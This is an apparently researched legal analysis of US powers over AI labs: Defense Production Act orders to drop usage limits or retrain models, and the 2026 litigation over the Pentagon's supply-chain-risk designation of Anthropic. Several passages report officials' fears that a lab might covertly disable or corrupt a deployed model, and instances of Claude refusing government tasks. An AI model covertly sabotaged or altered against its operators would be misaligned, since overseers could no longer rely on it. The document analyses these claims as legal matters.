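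The government used the Act in the civilian economy again during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 18 March 2020 Trump made both civilian-market findings for health and medical resources, including ventilators and protective equipment, and gave the health secretary power over their distribution nationwide. The next month the health department placed a rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, worth about $489 million. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also restricted exports of five kinds of protective equipment. In March 2021 Congress provided $10 billion for uses of the Act, mainly for medical supplies.

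The government has also started using the DPA's allocation power again. On 30 July 2026 Trump found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and critical, and that the country could not meet its defence needs without intervening in the civilian market (Greenberg Traurig, *Recent Executive Actions Affecting Critical Minerals and Materials*, 2026). A week later Commerce issued an allocation order for tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. For one year from 27 August 2026, sellers must reserve all their monthly sales of these materials for US buyers unless Commerce grants an exception. Requesting an exception does not suspend this duty, and customs officers may hold shipments during a review (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap*, 2026). Commerce skipped the usual advance consultation, citing urgency, and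 took comments afterwards.

Allocation is a much wider power than putting defence customers first in the queue, because the government can decide who may buy a product that it isn't buying itself, as with the scrap. Companies must accept allocation orders as they must rated orders, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* bars them from raising prices in response. Besides directives like the one on scrap, the regulation provides for "set-asides", which require a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. Reserving a tenth of a lab's computing capacity, for example, would fit that description. But Commerce's policy has been to allocate only when priority orders would be insufficient or would cause severe disruption, and that would be hard to show while several labs sell good models.

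The other prominent use of the DPA in 2026 came in June, when Trump invoked it over munitions shortages during the war with Iran. His memorandum relied on a section that lets companies and the government make "voluntary agreements", according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The aim was to let munitions makers collaborate in ways antitrust law might otherwise forbid, as Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explained. Because it compelled nobody, it is no precedent for ordering a lab to do anything. Many other headlines about a President "invoking" the Act concern Title III, its subsidy programme, for which the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in its 2027 budget, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

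### When the power expires

As of early December 2026, Title I is in force until 11 December. After it lapsed in autumn 2025, Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 and then until 30 September, and the September funding act set the current expiry date.

Congress has not given the Act a multi-year renewal like the one it passed in 2018. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, which makes another short extension the easy option. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed among the likely outcomes a stopgap into January or March 2027 and a larger package that would settle more of the expiring programmes at once.

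A lapse would have less effect than it might seem. The DPA's protection from customers' claims and its section on voluntary agreements do not expire. Commerce's regulation also draws on the Selective Service Act of 1948, which has its own priority power for military orders and would stay in force. The government has turned to that power before. The DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush delegated the Selective Service Act's priority power to Commerce on 8 January 1991. That power is for the armed forces, so a civilian agency wanting priority access to a model would have fewer alternatives.

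### The bill to narrow Title I

The main proposal for a long renewal is H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 25 February with members of both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. A separate Senate bill, S. 1452, proposed only a one-year extension with no changes, which would already have expired.

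H.R. 7688 would tie Title I to a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on invoking Title I generally. But the bill places the condition in the subsection on the civilian market, next to the scarcity findings, and that wording would let the Pentagon keep rating its own purchases in peacetime. I think this narrower reading is better, because the wider one would put hundreds of thousands of routine defence orders a year in doubt, and a 41–0 vote for that would be surprising. Even the wider reading might restrain a President only a little, because dozens of declared national emergencies are in force at any time, though the order would still have to address one of them.

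Some less noticed edits might matter as much to a lab. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the President would have to deem an order necessary. That would make an order to a fourth lab harder to justify, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell to the Pentagon. The bill would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days, and raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

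Supporters of limits argue that the Act has outgrown its purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention that both parties have used under an increasingly broad idea of national defence. Some members of Congress made a similar complaint about President Biden's clean-energy projects, although those used Title III money and the emergency condition would not have applied to them.

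The argument against requiring a declared emergency is that it would delay use of the Act. Some members already thought Trump should have used it sooner in the pandemic. Davidson told a 2025 hearing that Covid-19 had exposed "a reactive posture" and that a modern DPA should be proactive, according to Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025). That view is hard to reconcile with the emergency condition in his own bill.

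H.R. 7688 would widen the government's power over suppliers in one respect, by letting agencies waive or revise their Title I regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies" and critical minerals. If AI counts as a critical technology under the bill, an agency could waive these regulations, which contain a lab's best grounds for refusing an order.

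## Can it order a lab to drop its usage limits or retrain its model?

No court has decided either question. The government has a reasonable case for ordering a lab to supply its existing model without usage limits, but a much weaker one for ordering it to retrain the model. The Pentagon came closest to trying either in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic.

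### The ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage limit. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that if used for surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

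Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it provide its services without its usage limits. A Pentagon official quoted by The Deep Dive (2026) said the Act would compel Anthropic "to be used by the Pentagon regardless of if they want to or not".

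Officials did not agree on what an order would demand. In the meeting, Hegseth talked about contract restrictions. But a senior official in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, which sounds like retraining. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was over who sets the rules. Another official told Axios, "We need them and we need them now," because Claude was then the only model in the military's most sensitive systems.

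Amodei refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he also offered to keep Claude available, with the two limits in place, for as long as a move to another provider took. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later. Neither post mentioned the DPA, although Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out.

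The timing suggests why no order followed. Amodei's offer let the Pentagon keep using Claude for those months without compulsion, and OpenAI signed within hours. The only gain from an order would have been the removal of two limits on things the Pentagon said it did not want to do, and a judge would soon have examined an untested reading of the Act. An order would also have lost support in Congress, which had to renew the Act by 30 September. *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* accused the administration of trying "to extort American companies". Both senators are senior Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the renewal.

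Later official statements have been broader and vaguer than the February threat. Trump's June memorandum under the Act dealt with munitions. On 14 September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He named no statute in that post. Phillips reported that by the end of the week Trump was citing the DPA as a way to rein in dangerous AI, which is a different use of the Act from making a lab serve the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. Neither September statement revived that threat.

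### The same model without usage limits

The government would argue that it wants a product the lab already sells. In Rozenshtein's account of this argument, removing the usage limits changes the contract but leaves the model's weights and capabilities the same. The California ruling offers some support because it treated the limits as purely contractual. The government could demand their removal through a rated order, or through the allocation power, whose wording lets the President set conditions.

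The lab would answer that its limits are part of the service. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone, so the order demands a new product. A limit may reflect what a product is fit for. A crane rated for ten tonnes is not a twenty-tonne crane, even if a reckless customer could hang twenty tonnes from its hook. Amodei similarly objected to autonomous weapons because he thought the model was not fit for that use. He objected to mass surveillance mostly because he feared the model would be good at it, so the "different product" argument protects the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit.

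A lab could at first reject a rated order by arguing that its usage limits are regular terms of sale, if it treated its customers alike. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had always contained the two limits, and its ordinary commercial policy was stricter, so the company could show that it had not invented them to avoid an order. A lab that had waived a limit for one customer would find this harder to argue. Government lawyers could reply that the rule refers to terms of "sale or payment", which suggests price, credit and delivery rather than what a buyer does with the goods afterwards.

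Commerce can still override the refusal, so the regulation gives the lab only some delay and a written record of its objections. After that, the outcome of the dispute depends on the statute itself.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an order would hold up in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought that neither side had "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad allocation wording arguably favours the government. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Grantham-Philips of the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. He expected the government to lose because an order like that seemed to him "very out of bounds under the text of the law".

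On the text alone, Rozenshtein has the stronger argument. But Dodge is right about the history, and "conditions" naturally means something narrower than the government needs. When officials ration a scarce good, they set conditions on who receives it and how recipients may use it. In February, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted to be free of a condition the seller had set. Commerce's reluctance to use allocation would also weaken the government's case, because a rival had agreed to sell on the Pentagon's terms by the evening of 27 February.

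Winning would have gained the Pentagon less than the argument implies, because Claude would still have refused what it was trained to refuse. The order would mainly have protected the department and its contractors from a breach-of-contract claim, which Anthropic was poorly placed to bring when it could not see how they were using Claude.

### A retrained model

Retraining requires the lab to make something. The California court noted as undisputed that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The point came up in an argument about sabotage, but a lab could cite it as evidence that a retrained model is a new item.

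The case depends on whether Title I covers products that a company does not make. Two agencies that use the Act, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, have said that it does. The best textual support for their view is that the President may impose a contract on anyone he finds capable of performing it, whether or not the company has done similar work before. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, reads the same text more narrowly. If Congress had meant to make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

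Neither past practice nor Commerce's regulation settles the question. The 2020 ventilator order to General Motors, a carmaker, is only weak precedent for the broad reading, because the company was already working with a ventilator company and did not contest the order in court. The regulation lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which fits Baker's reading. But it makes an exception when Commerce directs otherwise, which makes sense only if Commerce believes it can require companies to accept such orders.

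The government could also argue that retraining is a service under the Act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. But that definition only establishes what kinds of work count as services, and leaves open whether a company must begin providing a service it has never offered.

Anthropic's history would hurt its case here. Amodei boasted in his statement that the company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers. In 2025, it also helped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention get past Claude's refusals. A government lawyer would say that adapting Claude for public agencies is a service Anthropic performs. The company could truthfully answer that it has never sold a model trained to have no safeguards, but that would narrow the dispute to how much adaptation is too much.

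A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue its government version was custom-built software and so outside the Act's rules for commercially available products. The argument seems weak, because many of the Pentagon's routine rated orders are for things that no civilian buys.

### The major questions doctrine

A lab resisting either kind of order would invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that a statute gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Vague or old wording is not enough, and judges are more suspicious when officials claim a sweeping power under a law that nobody had used that way for decades.

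The Supreme Court had just strengthened the argument. On 20 February 2026, four days before the ultimatum, it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers statute allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a sign that courts distrust large claims built on ambiguous text. Six justices rejected the tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three found an ordinary reading of the statute sufficient. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs at all, and a government lawyer defending a wartime order would make the same objection.

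The statute in the tariff case never mentioned tariffs, whereas the DPA expressly lets the President compel companies to accept contracts. A lab therefore has to argue about how far that power extends, and the doctrine helps the lab more the further a demand goes beyond requiring it to serve a customer sooner.

The major questions doctrine gives a lab almost no help against an ordinary priority order, which Congress described and agencies have issued for decades. It gives a little help against an order to drop usage limits. The economic stakes of two clauses in one company's contract are modest, and the government can point to the statute's words about conditions. A lab would have to argue that the order is politically significant because the clauses concern the surveillance of citizens and machines that kill.

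The doctrine could decide a case about retraining. The Act does not clearly say that the government can make a company redesign its product against its judgement, and Dodge says the government has never used it to force a company to make something the company considers unsafe. The government's theory also has no obvious limit. If capability is the only test, a President could order a drug company to make a medicine that its own scientists had rejected. Judges dislike approving a power whose limits nobody can describe. Baker demands a clear statement, which is much the same requirement, without relying on the doctrine by name.

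### The iPhone cases

The closest earlier attempt to make a technology company weaken its own product was the FBI's effort to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. The government used the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable an iPhone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. Apple fought the order. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused the government's request.

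Neither dispute produced an appeals court ruling, because the FBI got into both phones without Apple's help. The New York decision is at most persuasive authority. It also rested on the weakness of the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in other laws and does not itself give the government power to compel production. The DPA gives that power, so, as Rozenshtein says, the government would start with a stronger case against a lab than it had against Apple.

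The cases still help a lab in one respect, since the New York judge treated Congress's failure to grant the power as a reason to refuse, even though the government had a legitimate purpose in investigating a crime. Congress has likewise legislated on military AI without requiring vendors to remove safeguards. A court could again decide that this choice belongs to Congress, but it would have to explain why Congress did not already make it in the DPA.

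### Compelled speech

Apple also argued that making its engineers write code would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, but no court decided the question. A lab could make a more ambitious version of that argument.

The First Amendment argument against such an order starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A lab does something comparable when it decides what its model will value and refuse. Anthropic, for example, publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow. On this view, an order to remove the refusals forces the company to produce a model that expresses values the company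 rejects.

The government can reply that a model supplied to the military is a tool rather than the lab's speech. An intelligence analyst who asks Claude to sort intercepted messages does not take the result as Anthropic's opinion, and there is no public audience. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters, partly because hosting recruiters does not amount to agreeing with them. *Moody* does not rule out this argument. Several justices doubted how far its reasoning extends, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still expresses anything once it hands its decisions to an AI system.

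The government has weakened its own position here. In the lawsuits over the designation, it worried about undisclosed guardrails that carry out, in Lawfare's summary, "the company's private view of morality". If trained-in limits do that, they look more like expression and less like machine settings.

The tool argument still seems stronger than the compelled-speech claim for most military uses. It is even stronger when the order only demands that a lab drop its contract limits, because that doesn't require anyone to write or train anything. The compelled-speech claim is strongest when an order would require engineers to write new principles for the model and train it on them. It would also be stronger for a model that talks to the public than for one on a classified network.

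A separate First Amendment claim depends on the government's motive. Judge Lin held that Anthropic's public and private explanations of its limits were protected speech and that officials had punished the company for them. Her ruling did not address whether the limits themselves are speech. Under the same reasoning, a DPA order issued to punish a critic could fail even if the Act would have allowed an identical order issued without that motive.

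### Essential and a risk at once

Amodei called the February threats "inherently contradictory" because officials labelled Anthropic a security risk in one and Claude essential to security in the other. In March, Lin wrote that the contradiction "underscores the complete lack of prior notice or process", a line quoted in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. In August, she treated it as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

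The charge of contradiction fails logically because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and its unreliability is dangerous because the buyer depends on it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that a vendor the mission depends on creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives, and a government may consider buying out, commandeering or dropping the same troublesome supplier.

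The Pentagon's formal case eventually rested on the fear that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. An official who believed that would hardly order the same company to retrain the model, so the allegation is useful evidence against a retraining order. It is weaker evidence against an order for the existing copy, which the Pentagon could test and Anthropic could not alter once it was installed.

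Thayer also concedes in the statement that a company may decline the government's business. A compulsory order under the DPA takes away that choice, so even a defender of the Pentagon's stance on risk might not defend the order.

### What a lab could do on receiving an order

The lab would first reject the order in writing, on one of the grounds the regulation allows. That commits it to little, but if Commerce then directs it to accept the order, wilful disobedience is a crime.

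Bullock and Rozenshtein expect a lab to then comply under protest and immediately ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction that can come within days. Complying protects executives from prosecution, and by protesting, the lab makes clear that it has not accepted the government's view of the law. The judge would weigh the lab's chance of winning, any harm a later judgment could not repair, the hardship to each side and the public interest.

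At that hearing, a lab would find it easier to challenge an order to retrain its model than an order to drop its usage limits. Dropping the limits takes only a signature, so the government could have the change before the judge had read the papers. The lab would then struggle to show harm, since on a classified network it would not know whether anyone had used the model for a purpose the limits had ruled out. Retraining takes longer, which gives a court time to act before delivery. The harm is also easier to explain, because a lab cannot recall a model once the Pentagon holds a copy of its weights.

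An ongoing war would weaken a lab's request to block an order. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the supply-chain designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a conflict. Judge Lin had granted an injunction against related measures in March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. A lab would want to choose its court carefully and argue that an order would make it build something dangerous, since an argument about lost revenue has already failed once.

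## Can it exclude a lab that refuses its terms?

The Pentagon can exclude such a lab for now. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit let it keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel decision, along with much wider sanctions against Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

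An agency needs no special power to stop buying from a lab. But if it only cancels its own agreement, the lab's model might still be running in a planning tool that a contractor built. The supply-chain statutes add control over other companies' purchases, so the agency can make the contractor remove the model.

### Two statutes with different definitions

Congress passed the older law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it was concerned that the global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added section 4713 of title 41, which gives a similar power to the head of any agency.

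| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may exclude | The Secretary of Defense and a few other officials | The head of any federal agency |
| The risk | That "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use in the agency's work |
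| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Warning to the supplier | None under the statute | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Court review | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

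Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, and Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The power doesn't extend to other agencies or to equipment that a contractor buys incidentally, so it doesn't cover a shipbuilder whose accountants use Claude. A writer in Just Security described it as a tailored power to override the usual contracting process for the country's most sensitive military systems.

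Under section 4713, an agency head who invokes urgency may exclude a supplier before giving it notice and a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit explained that the agency must provide both "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent need. Hegseth relied on this exception against Anthropic.

### The ban, the boycott and the two designations

Trump's ban of 27 February covered every federal agency and was meant to be permanent, but he cited no statute for it. In the post ordering the designation, Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant a defence contractor would have lost its military work for running a customer-service chatbot on Claude. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes that example from Judge Lin's March ruling.

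Civilian agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked access to Claude. Over the following days the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. None of these agencies had made a supply-chain finding of its own.

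The Pentagon produced its paperwork after the announcement. On 2 March Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here."

Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also objected that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during a live operation.

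On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The ban also went into every current and future contract with defence suppliers.

Some suppliers had already used Claude to help build products they were selling to the government. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance on such products. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that if all the restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its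 total 2026 revenue.

### The California case

Anthropic had to sue twice over the same dispute because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to actions under section 4713. Its complaints about section 3252, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March Lin blocked all three measures while the case went on. She wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing vendors. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reported that Michael said afterwards that the administration still viewed Anthropic as a supply-chain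 risk. He had a legal basis for saying so, because the section 4713 designation remained in force.

Lin's final judgment of 27 August, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, made most of those protections permanent. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She cited a 2010 Senate report about counterfeit or malicious code and the Pentagon's 2012 instruction, which described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

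The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once it is installed, the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a later version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of the company.

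The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would be enough, but there was no discussion of milder measures in the file or in his letters to the congressional committees. Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulation assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements had substantially motivated those measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, not just that it could have. Lin found that it had failed to do so. Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret clearance and praised its product. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised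 a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael's memo listed the press coverage among its reasons.

Lin also found a breach of due process. A company has a protected interest when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. Except in a real emergency, officials must tell the company their unclassified reasons and let it answer before they act. Anthropic learned the reasons only after suing, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to installed models.

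The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the President's constitutional powers, mainly because the company had barely argued it. She also found that five agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA, had not taken final action that Anthropic could challenge under a separate law on agency sanctions. But the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott.

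### The D.C. Circuit case

The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion. On 8 April it declined to suspend the exclusion but expedited the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court's order described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's determination, a description that favoured the government on the free-speech claim.

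At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision in case the first no longer covered it (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and the court joined the two.

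Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

#### What counts as manipulation

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to address sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign equipment, whereas Anthropic restricts Claude openly. The majority instead took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's rehearing petition as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a lab that trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating how the model functions. Katsas therefore called manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he had no reason to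 doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on its conduct, regardless of motive.

Katsas pointed out that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. An argument over a live operation abroad followed. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Katsas concluded that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could control an installed model, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

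The statute's wording gives this reading some support. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, and "any person" includes people with no hostile purpose. But every software maker arranges and controls how its product works. If that alone is manipulation, the definition excludes almost nobody, and the only real limits left are the agency head's written findings on necessity and milder measures.

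Henderson interpreted the disputed word from the words around it. She thought Congress was concerned with subversive or deceptive interference in government technology, not with a company enforcing known restrictions on its own product. Lawyers often read a general term at the end of a list this way, as covering only things similar to those listed before it. Her reading limits the power, but it might leave the Pentagon without a remedy under section 4713 if an honest supplier's restrictions endangered an operation.

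#### Due process and free speech

The majority rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, and had given the company a fair chance to contest it. It treated the procedural failings as harmless because hearing from Anthropic beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This is an uncomfortable argument for a court to accept, because it gives the most protection to officials who have already made up their minds.

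Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. He found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported tighter AI regulation. He reached this conclusion despite Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", which Anthropic had cited as evidence of retaliation.

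### Where the rulings agree and where they conflict

The courts' readings of the statutes do not conflict. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Section 3252, the 2010 law, requires an "adversary", a word that suggests malice. Section 4713, the 2018 law, refers to "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require a bad motive. A company can therefore be a risk under section 4713 without being one under section 3252.

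The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an unauthorised boycott as well as a designation, and a court could reasonably see the ban and boycott as punishment while accepting a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work. This difference does not fully resolve the conflict, because Lin held that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory too. Hegseth signed that designation and the section 4713 determination, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, on the same day and after the same quarrel. Henderson's questions at the hearing show that her court also had Michael's memo.

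The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The best evidence for Katsas's view is the ultimatum of 24 February, since Anthropic refused the clause and Hegseth then did what he had threatened. The best evidence for Lin's is the memo, because it is hard to see why Michael would list hostile press coverage as a risk if speech had nothing to do with the decision.

The government's lawyers made Katsas's account harder to accept when they argued in California that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of" what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause on 27 February would not have saved the company. If so, the refusal cannot be the whole explanation. The most likely explanation may be that Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it refused the clause, and that officials tried to cut it off from everyone else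 because of its public criticism.

The rulings also conflict on due process. Lin relied on *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August decision about a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court required the government to give notice and a chance to rebut the evidence before attaching such a label, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later, the panel accepted after-the-fact notice for Anthropic. Section 4713 allows delay in urgent cases, but a statute cannot authorise less process than the Constitution requires.

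Lin and the majority also drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. The refusals Lin discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped to fix them. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation abroad. Lin saw both incidents as misunderstandings that the parties had cleared up, while the majority saw them as reasons to doubt that Claude would work when a commander needed it.

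### What is in force now

The section 4713 exclusion is in force, so the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar those products from the rest of the government. The panel delayed when its decision takes effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the delay gives Anthropic little relief because the court had already refused to suspend the exclusion.

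Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation are not in force because of the California judgment. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

In practice, a contractor may use Claude for its own business and for civilian agencies, but not in work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models risk breaching their contracts and losing a service in the middle of a project.

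On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also says that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due-process decisions, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

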